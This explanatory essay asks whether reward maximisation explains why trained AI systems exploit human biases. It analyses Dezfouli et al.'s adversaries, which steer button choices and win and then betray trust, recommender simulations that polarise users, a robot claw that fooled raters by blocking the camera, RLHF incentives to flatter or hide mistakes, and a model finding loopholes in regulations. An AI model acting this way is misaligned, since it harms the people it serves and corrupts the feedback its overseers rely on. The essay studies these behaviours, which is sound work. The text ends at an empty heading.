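# Does maximising reward explain why AI systems exploit human biases?

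## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program for a task in which people repeatedly chose between two buttons. Before each choice, the program decided which button would pay out. It had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each button, so neither was better overall, but people still pressed the button the researchers had picked as the target 70% of the time.

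The program learned to do this by reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems on a numerical score called the reward. Some other systems trained this way have also come to benefit from the predictable errors of the people they deal with. A simple explanation is that such a system maximises reward, and makes use of people's errors because doing so is one way to raise it. Researchers dispute this explanation, and much of the disagreement arises because "maximises", "exploits" and "explains" each have more than one meaning.

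### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

A reinforcement learning system acts in steps. At each step, it takes an action based on its state, which is the information it has at that moment, and then receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. For the button program, the state was the person's record so far plus the count of payouts already placed, and the action was to place a payout on the left button, the right one, both or neither. The program received a reward whenever the person (in training, a model of a person) pressed the target button. This reward was separate from the cent that the person collected for each payout.

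The goal, in the standard account that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in its overview of the field, is to choose the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

V_π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, each a is the action that π picks in the state beside it, R is the reward, and E is the average over chance events and other people's possible actions. The optimal policy is the one that makes V largest. Because the sum runs over the whole interaction, an action that earns no reward now can still be optimal if it leads to states where reward is easy to get.

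For most interesting problems, nobody can calculate the optimal policy, so training works towards it by trial and adjustment. The system starts with more or less arbitrary choices and tries variations. An algorithm then changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times, but it is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy, because the system can settle on actions that work fairly well without ever trying the ones that work best.

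Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) state in *Reward is enough* that, from one agent's point of view, other agents are part of the environment it observes and affects, and that this environment may include humans. The mathematics has no separate term for people. A person's habit of trusting a confident tone affects the sum of rewards in the same way as the position of a wall in a maze.

Chatbot answers don't come with a score, as games do, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases one on people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the usual three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers, which gives a base policy. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number r. The fitting assumes that people prefer answer A to answer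 B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Under this assumption, people prefer A half the time when the two numbers are equal, and about 73% of the time when A's is one point higher. Finally, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of r minus a KL penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from the base policy. They use a reward model because the true human reward "cannot be accessed", as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it. The score in RLHF is therefore a prediction of what raters would prefer, which may differ from what serves them.

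### What counts as exploitation

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), described rules of thumb by which people judge probabilities and quantities, such as guessing an unknown number by adjusting from one they already have. The rules take little effort and usually work, but they lead to "systematic and predictable errors". A bias, in this sense, is a systematic, predictable departure from the choice that would best serve a person's own goals. This predictability makes a bias useful to a learning system, since training can only build a policy on errors that recur. Weakness is a broader term for any limit that a system can benefit from, including fatigue, misplaced trust and missing information as well as bias.

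Exploitation means gaining reward because of a person's bias or weakness, through behaviour that would not earn reward against someone without it. The test is whether the behaviour would still earn reward if the person lacked the bias but faced the same rules and had the same information hidden from them.

Poker shows why the test is needed, because bluffing looks like exploitation but often isn't. In a simplified hand, the pot holds one unit. Player A is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing card, and may bet one more unit. If A bets, player B must call or fold without seeing A's card. A always bets with the winning card, but must choose how often to bet with the losing one. A's average takings, in units, are as follows.

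| How often A bluffs with the losing card | Against a B who makes the best possible reply | Against a B who folds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Bluffing half the time raises A's winnings from 0.50 to 0.75 against an opponent who makes no mistakes. This is good play, because it relies only on the hidden card, which no one in B's position could see. Bluffing every time earns the most against a B who folds too readily, but it does worse than moderate bluffing against a B who has caught on and always calls. The extra 0.10 it earns when B folds too readily comes entirely from B's habit, so it is exploitation. An observer who saw only one bluff could not tell whether it was good play or exploitation.

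Game theorists already use "exploit" in roughly this way. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone) is for both players to play each move a third of the time. The proposed program watches an opponent for a while and tries to exploit them only if their play strays far enough from equilibrium. This caution makes sense because a policy tuned to one opponent's habit is itself open to attack, as the bottom row of the table shows. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) addresses the same trade-off between gaining from an opponent's mistakes and keeping a guaranteed minimum.

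The test also applies to commerce, though less precisely. *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) distinguishes a firm's investments in making a product more valuable from its investments in raising hidden prices that only naive customers pay. A customer who reads the contract closely would buy the better product but avoid the hidden fee. Outside a game, it is harder to say who counts as unbiased, because nobody has written down the rules or the customer's goals.

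An adversarial setting, such as poker for money, is one in which the system's reward rises when the person does worse by their own standards. The button task is a less clear case, even though the researchers call their program an "adversary". A person could expect to collect 25 of the 50 payouts by pressing at random, and would also collect 25 by pressing only the target button, so the program could steer people without reducing their expected payouts. This steering still meets the test for exploitation, because the program would have gained nothing from a person whose presses did not follow the payouts. Exploitation can therefore occur when the two sides' interests are not opposed, and plenty of adversarial play, such as the moderate bluff, involves no exploitation.

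Manipulation is related to exploitation but defined differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four things a definition might involve. Exploitation requires neither secrecy nor intent. A poker player who tells B "you fold too much" and keeps bluffing still exploits the habit for as long as B keeps folding.

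### Can, tends to, must

People who say that reward maximisation leads to exploitation may be making the modest claim that reward training can produce exploitation, or a very large one. One good case is enough to establish the modest claim, and the button program is probably one.

The claim that reward training tends to produce exploitation is a claim about frequency. It means that exploitation is common enough to be expected in the systems people actually train, with the rewards they actually use. No single experiment could show this, and an experiment designed to produce exploitation is especially weak evidence of how often it arises when nobody intends it.

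The large claim, that the objective entails exploitation, is false without conditions. If it were true, anyone who knew the reward and the people involved could deduce the behaviour without examining the system. But a system rewarded for forecasting rainfall has nobody to exploit, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people will often have no incentive to change them. The version worth arguing about is that maximising reward requires exploiting a bias when doing so brings more total reward than any other option open to the system. This is close to true by definition for the optimal policy, but it is difficult to extend to a trained system.

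*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. For example, suppose a service that recommends content scores well when it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the less predictable users is present. The incentive stays hidden if the algorithm does not account for how its recommendations change the audience. Even a revealed incentive may not be pursued, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away. The argument from reward maximisation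 shows only that an incentive is present, while an experiment on a finished system shows what that system pursues.

### Explaining the best policy and explaining a system

"Explains" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a chatbot trained with RLHF praises a poor business plan. One explanation starts from the objective. Raters tend to like praise, the reward model has learned this, and so the policy with the highest score gives praise. This describes what the best policy would do, and it can be correct even if no one has ever built the chatbot. Another explanation describes how this particular chatbot came to give praise. The reward training may have pushed it towards praise, or the base policy may already have tended to give praise because people flatter each other in the text it learned from. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour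 by imitating human writing, in which case looking at the objective alone will mislead. The difference matters in practice because if the praise came from the text, a better reward model would not remove its source, though it might still train the habit away.

Silver and colleagues mostly offer explanations of the first kind, and defend them as deeper. They argue that an animal's ability to tell crocodiles from logs makes sense once one sees that it keeps the animal from being eaten. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) replies with the example of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who observes that noses were formed to bear spectacles, and thus we have spectacles. The objection is that finding a purpose a feature serves does not reveal what produced it. This seems right as an objection to explanations of a given system's history, but it does not apply to a derivation of what the highest-scoring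 policy would be, provided that nobody presents the derivation as history. Silver and colleagues also suggest that powerful learning systems in rich environments will in practice acquire the behaviour that reward favours, but they call this a conjecture and give no guarantee of how much experience it would take.

Four views of the short explanation recur in the literature. Not all of them conflict, because some are about the best policy and others are about the systems that training produces.

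- The objective is enough: a capable system that maximises reward will come to use whatever in its environment raises reward, and people's errors are in its environment.
- It depends on the training set-up: Krueger and colleagues found that a change of learning algorithm, with the reward left alone, could switch an unwanted behaviour on, so the objective by itself settles too little.
- Training builds habits and not a pursuit of reward: the researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which leaves a system with dispositions that once paid off and no particular interest in reward as such.
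- Results from games say little about life outside them: the experiments use short tasks with a handful of possible moves, and Dezfouli and colleagues themselves warn that a model of human choice may predict badly in situations its data never covered.

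## The case that exploitation follows from maximising reward

People who think the objective is enough reason roughly as follows:

1. The person is part of the system's environment, and the system's reward depends on what the person does.
2. The person's choices are partly predictable, including choices that go against their own goals.
3. Some of those predictable choices allow the system to earn more total reward than it could earn in any other way.
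4. A system that maximises reward takes whichever course brings the most.

Conclusion: a system that maximises reward exploits the person's biases.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, give a version of this argument for programs such as the one that picks a user's next video. The user is the program's environment, and the program earns reward only when the user clicks, buys or shares. It can earn that reward by serving the user when their goals coincide, but when they differ it can also do so by exploiting the mental shortcuts the user relies on to decide. The program doesn't have to understand those shortcuts. Burr and colleagues point out that developers who compare two versions of a page, or an algorithm that adjusts itself, may find a highly effective trick by chance and keep using it.

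The first two premises are fairly safe. Clicks plainly affect the reward of a program that earns reward from clicks, and psychologists have documented predictable errors since the 1970s. The third premise needs checking case by case, because exploiting an error does not always increase reward. The fourth holds for the optimal policy, but for a trained system it is only a prediction. Steinhardt supports this prediction in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, arguing that if a capability would help a system get a lower training loss (the error score that training reduces), it "will likely emerge in the future", even if current systems show little of it. This is a rule of thumb for forecasting, and much of the argument's application to real systems depends on it.

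### Rock-paper-scissors

The third premise is easy to check in games, because the rules fix the reward for each outcome. Suppose a person plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. The system gets a reward of 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

| System's policy | Wins | Loses | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
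| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response to this person. It earns about 100 over a thousand rounds, while the equilibrium policy of choosing each move with equal probability averages zero against any opponent.

A best response never earns less than the equilibrium policy against the same opponent, because the equilibrium policy is one of the options it was chosen from. A mixed policy earns the weighted average of what its moves earn, so any move that earns less than the best one available lowers the average. The best response therefore earns strictly more whenever the equilibrium policy sometimes makes such a move against that opponent.

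In rock-paper-scissors, a reward-maximising system can exploit any tendency to favour some moves over others. If the person plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then on average rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These rewards add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which requires r = p = s.

In other games, a system can't earn more by adapting to its opponent's biases. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting is therefore both the equilibrium policy and the best response to every opponent. The system earns more if its opponent cooperates out of misplaced trust, but knowing about that trust gives the system no reason to play differently.

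The table also assumes that the system already knows the person's odds of playing each move. A small bias can be exploited for some gain, but it takes many rounds to detect. A learner that always played paper and tracked its winnings would need roughly 275 rounds before an average gain of 0.1 stood two standard errors above zero.

Some habits give an opponent a much larger advantage. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) studied games of wins, ties and losses in which every move beats at least one other move and loses to at least one. A player who sees the opponent's moves can win nearly every round against several kinds of biased opponent, even without knowing in advance which move beats which or ever learning who won a round.

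One of these opponents commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome is due because it hasn't come up lately. The opponent always plays the move that beats whichever of the player's moves has appeared least often. In rock-paper-scissors, the winning method works like this:

1. In rounds 1 to 3, the player chooses rock, then paper, then scissors. By round 3, scissors is the only move the player hasn't used, so the opponent plays rock. The player now knows that rock beats scissors.
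2. In rounds 4 to 6, the player goes through all three moves again, leaving rock until last. In round 6 the opponent expects rock and plays paper, which reveals that paper beats rock.
3. In rounds 7 and 8, the player uses rock and paper but not scissors, so scissors becomes overdue.
4. From round 9 onwards, the player chooses paper every time. The opponent keeps expecting scissors and keeps playing rock, and the player wins every round.

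The player now earns 1 per round, ten times what constant paper earned in the table. This is evidence of how much a player can gain from an opponent's habit, but not of what a player would learn through reward training. Blum and Dutz wrote the method knowing which bias they faced, and their player never sees a reward it could learn from.

Even with this method, a player who can't see the results has no guarantee of winning a single round against an opponent who always plays the same move, because that opponent never reveals what beats it. Blum and Dutz consider only opponents who follow fixed rules. They leave open how well a player could do against people who randomise, and note that some random strategies would prevent any rival from earning more than equilibrium play does.

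### Selling a way out of a bet

A similar calculation works outside games. Suppose a person faces an even chance of winning or losing 100 dollars, which is worth zero on average. They weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a figure that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that they judge the odds correctly and that losing twice as much feels exactly twice as bad. To this person, the bet feels like

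0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −62.5

Paying a guaranteed c dollars feels like −2.25c, so the person will pay to escape the bet as long as 2.25c is below 62.5, that is, up to about $27.78.

Now suppose a program sells the escape and its reward is its income. It takes over the bet, which costs it nothing on average, and keeps the price. The buyer accepts prices of 10, 20 and 27 dollars but refuses 30. A program that tries different prices and repeats the ones that earned more will end up just below 27.8 dollars. It needs a record of prices and sales, but no concept of loss aversion. A buyer who weighed gains and losses equally would refuse every price above zero, so all of the program's income comes from this buyer weighing losses more heavily.

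It is less obvious that this weighting is a bias. Someone who dreads losing 100 dollars may be glad to pay 27.8 to avoid the bet, and the program has then sold them something they wanted, much as an insurer does. The case for calling it a bias is stronger when the bets are repeated. A buyer who judges a hundred such bets one at a time pays up to about 2,780 dollars to avoid them all. If the same buyer, with the same dislike of losses, judged the hundred bets as a single gamble, they would pay only about 220 dollars, because most of the wins and losses cancel out. The program can therefore earn more than twelve times as much by offering a way out of each bet separately, and that difference comes from how the buyer frames the choice.

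However, the other side doesn't always gain from a person's loss aversion. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, paired simulated learners that maximise expected reward with simulated people who follow prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily, and misjudge probabilities. The simulations covered seven games with two moves per player, and each run lasted 50,000 rounds.

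In the prisoner's dilemma, the two kinds of player were hardly distinguishable, and nearly every pairing settled on mutual defection. This follows from the premises, since defecting earns the most reward whatever the other player's psychology. Matching Pennies is more informative. Each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. When players could remember the last two rounds, prospect theory changed nearly a tenth of the simulated person's moves in some settings, yet the two sides' rewards stayed almost equal. When players had no memory, the simulated person did better than the reward maximiser. Neither side had a clear advantage in Chicken, where both players lose heavily if neither backs down.

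The simulated person did badly in Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Each player earns 3 for meeting at their own favourite place, 2 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In some versions without memory, the simulated person went to the other player's favourite place about nine times in ten and to their own the rest of the time, which earned them nothing. Waldner and colleagues explain this by diminishing sensitivity: when both options are far above the reference point, the difference between them has little effect on the choice. But the reward maximiser also earns nothing from a missed meeting, so this error cut its average reward from 3 to about 2.7.

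Both players in these experiments are simulated, the learners are very simple, and Waldner and colleagues leave open whether human-like players are at a disadvantage. The results still give reason not to assume that a system benefits just because a person is biased. A bias can change a person's choices without benefiting the other player, and it can leave both worse off.

### People who change

The rock player and the buyer of escapes never change, but real people notice patterns, form habits and revise their opinions. Let z stand for whatever in a person governs their next choice, such as their memory of earlier rounds, their trust in the other side or their tastes. Each action a by the system moves the person from z to a new condition z′, so z becomes part of the state that the best policy has to take into account. The best action is the one that maximises

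R(z, a) + E[V(z′)]

where R is the reward now and V(z′) is the most that the system can expect to earn afterwards from the person as they will then be. Nobody has to give the system a separate goal of shaping people, because the second term already includes the gains from doing so.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a small example in which a program recommends 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user and earns reward from clicks. For each article, the program chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side harden users' views and make them more likely to click on articles from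 their own side, up to a 75% chance.

Recommending only left-wing articles to this user would earn 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, showing those first would earn about 1 click and the remaining 20 articles would earn 15, for a total of about 16. The program that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained found a similar plan. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing the user's leanings and most of the second quarter showing articles from the opposing side. It then went back to the user's own side and collected the extra clicks. It did this with every type of user except the centrist.

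Kasirzadeh and Evans built the hardening effect into the simulation, so their result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect where one exists. It is not evidence about how strongly real readers react.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) claims that training for long-run engagement creates a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes a related incentive, which it takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A recommender predicts its users better if it makes them more predictable. In the simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A recommender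 that considered only users' current desires pushed them the same way, though less far. Some of the shift therefore happened without any incentive to plan for it, which counts against an explanation based on long-run reward alone. At the time, nobody had measured how much harmful preference shifting happened in practice.

### People who supply the reward

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgements. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) claim in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that any system trained towards higher reward is "inherently incentivized to influence the source" of that reward by whatever means it can. If the source is a user clicking a thumbs-up button, those means include flattery, false reassurance and hiding a mistake.

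*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early example from research published in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips of a robot claw and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The clips showed the scene from a single angle, and the claw learned to appear to grasp the object by placing itself between it and the camera. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which made the trick less convincing without changing the goal of pleasing the judges.

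In standard RLHF, the reinforcement learning can't influence the source of the feedback, because the raters finish their work before it starts. It can only favour answers that fit the tastes and errors already recorded in their ratings. It could change the raters only if they were still giving feedback while training continued, as when users' reactions feed into the next round. Williams, Carroll and colleagues were concerned with this arrangement, although they used simulated users in their experiments.

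The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a version of this case for a general audience in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He suspects that sycophancy, cheating and overconfidence come from reinforcement learning that is "relentlessly optimizing" for user approval, engagement and test scores, and he calls the result distorted intelligence. He blames the measures more than maximising itself, since he recommends measures that are harder to game and models confined to well-defined domains.

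He added in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, collected by his fellow economist Gans (2026), that goal-driven behaviour shouldn't be confused with intelligence, because plants and insects show it too. The seller of escapes fits this description, since it finds a profitable price by trial and error, without understanding the buyer.

### From the best policy to a trained system

These calculations are about what would earn the most reward. A trained system will exploit a bias only if the exploit is available to it, earns more reward than the alternatives, and occurs during training.

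Whether a system can exploit a bias depends on what it can do and whom it encounters. A program that can't set prices can't charge people to get out of a bet. A system trained by self-play, against copies of itself, may never play a person who favours rock in rock-paper-scissors, in which case it can't learn that bias from experience.

Whether exploiting a bias increases total reward depends on all the consequences, including how the person reacts. Always playing paper earns 0.1 a round against the rock player, but it loses every round if the person notices and switches to scissors. A buyer who realises they have overpaid may stop dealing with the seller. If the system's total reward reflects the lost business, the best policy may be to charge less or not exploit the bias at all. This is consistent with the argument from reward maximisation, which implies that the same objective can favour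 exploiting a one-time visitor but treating a regular customer well.

The remaining question is whether a model finds the exploit during training. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with loopholes in rules instead of biases in people. They wrote 72 simulated rule systems and based 32 of them on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. A language model, which was not told to look for loopholes, read the rules and the scoring system and proposed a strategy. A second model worked out the consequences and gave a score. Whenever a loophole worked, a new rule closed it and training continued.

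One system rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model suggested buying tickets for longer journeys and skipping the last leg, carrying only hand luggage, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings. This plan matched nine of the ten loopholes that the removed amendments had addressed. Across the 32 real cases, reward training recovered 61.25% of the known loopholes. Making penalties up to 20 times as heavy delayed the first success but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

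This supports the prediction that training finds whatever earns reward, but the comparison figures weaken it as evidence about reward training in particular. With the same number of attempts, the original model recovered 53.75% of the real loopholes without further training, so it could already find most of what the trained model found. On the invented rule systems, reward training recovered about 52% of the planted loopholes in both sets, while the best alternative method recovered 52% in one and 61% in the other. The result may also not extend from rules to people, because the model could read the rules in its prompt, whereas a system usually has to infer a person's biases from their behaviour.

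Other researchers who accept the argument also treat whether a system will discover how to exploit people as a separate question. Williams and colleagues write that exploitation of feedback is "not a given" even when every user can be exploited, because their method relies on random sampling to find answers that get more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple learning algorithm for their news experiment because it provably approaches the optimal policy. The larger neural networks used in industry might have settled on a good, harmless policy and missed the one with higher reward.

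Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between having an opportunity to manipulate users and exploiting it, much as Krueger and colleagues distinguished between incentives that are present and incentives that a system pursues. Manipulating users is "learnable" if changing their opinions would raise the program's expected reward. The program exploits this opportunity only if its recommendations differ from those that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

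## Experiments in which trained adversaries steer human choices

Simulated users have only the weaknesses that programmers give them, so experiments on them can't show whether reward training finds errors that real people make. Dezfouli and colleagues tested trained programs on 660 people in three tasks: the two-button task, a test of attention and a game of trust. In each task the program, or adversary, controlled part of what a person saw or received, and its reward depended on what the person did next.

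### Training against a model of people

The adversary for the button task went through hundreds of thousands of training steps, and few volunteers would sit through that many. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained it on a model of people:

1. They recorded people doing the task in its ordinary form, with no adversary, and fitted a learner model to the recordings. The learner model is a small neural network. At each step it takes in the person's last action, the outcome and anything new on the screen, updates its internal record of the session, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives high probabilities to the actions that people actually took.
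2. They stopped adjusting the learner model and trained the adversary against it. The adversary chose what the learner model experienced, the learner model responded, and the adversary's reward depended on whether the response suited the goal the researchers had set.
3. They ran the finished adversary on new people. In the button task and the trust game, the learner model now followed each person's actions and passed its internal record to the adversary as a summary of the session so far.

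The adversary never interacted with a person during training, so it could learn to exploit only those habits that had appeared in ordinary play and that the learner model had captured.

Dezfouli and colleagues also selected for success in the button task, where they tried 18 combinations of training settings, measured each at nine points during training, and kept the adversary that steered the learner model best. This is a sensible way to find out whether a program can steer people, but it gives little idea of what an average training run would produce.

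### Steering people towards a button

Each session of the button task lasted 100 presses. The learner model came from 484 people's choices, which Dan and Loewenstein had published in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) for a competition to design payout schedules. Dezfouli and colleagues then recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. These 157 people pressed the target button 70% of the time.

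The rule that each button must hold exactly 25 payouts doesn't prevent this, because people discover a payout only by pressing the button that holds it. Suppose a person presses the target on 70 of the 100 turns. If the adversary scattered the payouts at random, the person would find about 17.5 of the target's payouts and 7.5 of the other button's, and both buttons would pay on a quarter of presses.

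Now suppose the adversary places the target's payouts on turns when the person is 85% likely to press the target, and the other button's payouts on turns when the person is only 10% likely to press it. The person gets about 21 payouts from the target and 2.5 from the other button. In their experience, the target pays on 30% of presses and the other button on 8%, so it is reasonable for them to prefer the target. Favouring the button that has paid more often is usually a good habit, but it misleads people here because the adversary chooses which payouts they see.

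The adversary's success therefore depends on predicting the learner model's next press. Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated sessions to see how the adversary used its predictions. In one session, it began with an unbroken run of payouts on the target button. Once the learner model had settled on that button, the adversary started assigning the other button's payouts to trials where it predicted the learner model would press the target, so that they would go unseen. It also made the target pay out less often, which saved payouts for later and hardly weakened the preference. When the learner model tried the other button, the adversary briefly made the target pay out more often.

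In another session, the learner model tended to alternate between the buttons. After pressing the other button and getting nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next turn. The adversary placed a payout on the other button for that turn, which used up the payout with little risk that the learner model would find it.

These tactics suit a particular kind of player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of what each button is worth. After each press, it updates the estimate for the button it pressed:

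new Q = old Q + α × (payout − old Q)

Here the payout is 1 or 0, and α sets how quickly the estimate moves. The algorithm usually presses the button with the higher Q. In the first half of the session, the adversary for Q-learning gave the target only a few payouts and the other button none, which was enough to keep the target ahead. It saved most of the other button's payouts for late in the session, when it also raised the target's payouts to cancel their effect. The real Q-learning algorithm chose the target 73.4% of the time, although the adversary had no information about what kind of algorithm it faced.

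Each adversary lost most of its effect when Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the opponents. The figures are the share of presses on the target, and all the opponents are learner models.

| | Model fitted to people | Model fitted to Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained for people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Adversary trained for Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar in simulations. A program that adjusted payouts to suit a Q-learning player steered 70% of the player's presses to its target, but a program they had built for a different model of choice steered only 52%. Each adversary had learned a best response to one way of playing, which was of little use against another. Both had the same reward, so knowing it would not have been enough to predict either adversary's tactics.

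The same dependence helps to explain why the adversary did better in simulation than with people. Measured from an even split between the buttons, its effect was 26.4 percentage points in simulation and 20 with people, so about three-quarters carried over. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose choices trained the model. The model may also predict badly outside the ordinary sessions it was fitted to, which is where an adversary pushes it. An adversary that gets as much as it can from the model will also exploit the model's mistakes, which doesn't help it against a person. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their learner models very small, with between 3 and 10 units, partly to limit this. They also propose refitting the model to people's behaviour under the adversary and repeating the process, and conjecture that this would often converge.

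### Getting people to make mistakes

The second task measured whether people could hold back a habitual response. A shape appeared on the screen in each of 350 trials. In 90% of them (the "go" trials) people had to press the space bar, and in the rest (the "no-go" trials) they had to do nothing. The adversary earned reward when people made mistakes. It could change the order of the trials but not the number of each kind.

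Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 770 people who had seen the trials in random order. This time the adversary received only how far the session had gone and how many trials of each kind it had used. It had no information about the individual participant, so it could exploit only weaknesses that many people share. It spread the no-go trials through the session but put more of them towards the end, when people in the random-order version had been more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all at the end would probably have backfired, because people would have needed to stay alert only for a short stretch.

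The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 with a random order, an increase of nearly a quarter but only about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem modest but argue that such a simple task leaves little room for manipulation. In both conditions, they excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors. This removes people who weren't trying, but it would also remove anyone the adversary had pushed over that limit, so the true effect could be larger.

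A person whose attention never lapsed would do equally well in any order. The extra mistakes therefore count as exploitation, although the weakness is probably fatigue or habit and has little to do with how people weigh their options.

### Winning trust and using it up

In both of these tasks, Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary directly for the behaviour they hoped to produce. The third task is more informative about reward maximisation, because one version of the adversary was rewarded only for the money it made.

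The game has an investor, played by a person, and a trustee, played by the adversary. In each of 10 rounds, the investor receives 20 units and sends any number of them, x, to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount. The trustee then repays an amount r, which for the adversary could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it had received. At the end of the round:

- the investor has 20 − x + r
- the trustee has 3x − r

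Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid at random. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. A trustee that maximises its earnings therefore has to choose when to repay, since each unit it repays is lost now but may lead the person to invest more next round, and the experimenter triples whatever is invested.

They fitted a learner model to these games and trained two adversaries on it. One received its own earnings as its reward in every round. The other received no reward until the end of the game, when it was penalised in proportion to the gap between the two players' total earnings.

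The earnings-maximising adversary, which played 209 people, began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. In the last round, with no future investment to protect, it repaid nothing. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fairness-rewarded adversary. Gaining trust and then betraying it followed from a reward for money, a fixed number of rounds and a model of how people respond to repayments, though neither behaviour was itself rewarded.

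However, calling all of this exploitation would go too far. An investor who cares only about money, and knows that the trustee does too, would never send anything. The trustee will keep everything in round 10, so the investor should send nothing then. That gives the trustee no reason to repay in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The trustee would earn nothing from this investor, so the adversary's earnings do depend on trust. But an investor who thinks the trustee might be honest has good reason to send some money to find out. Part of the adversary's profit therefore resembles the profit from a moderate bluff in poker, because the investor can't know whether the trustee is honest. Another part may come from people being slow to react when repayments fall, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

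The fairness-rewarded adversary played 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the other trustees. When the investor sends x units, both players earn the same amount in that round if the trustee repays r = 2x − 10. For example, if the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, repays 10, and both end with 20. An investor who sends fewer than 5 stays ahead even if the trustee repays nothing. The adversary could therefore close the gap only if people invested at least 5 units, and in the early rounds it made large repayments to small investors, much as the earnings-maximising adversary did. Later its repayments became roughly proportional to the investments.

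Both adversaries steered people, and both had the same learner model, training method and possible repayments. The researchers changed only the reward, which determined whether the adversary used its predictions about people to take their money or to share it. This supports the view that the objective matters a great deal. It also counts against the idea that a system trained to maximise reward will automatically work against people, because the adversary rewarded for fairness was maximising reward too.

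### Schedules designed by hand

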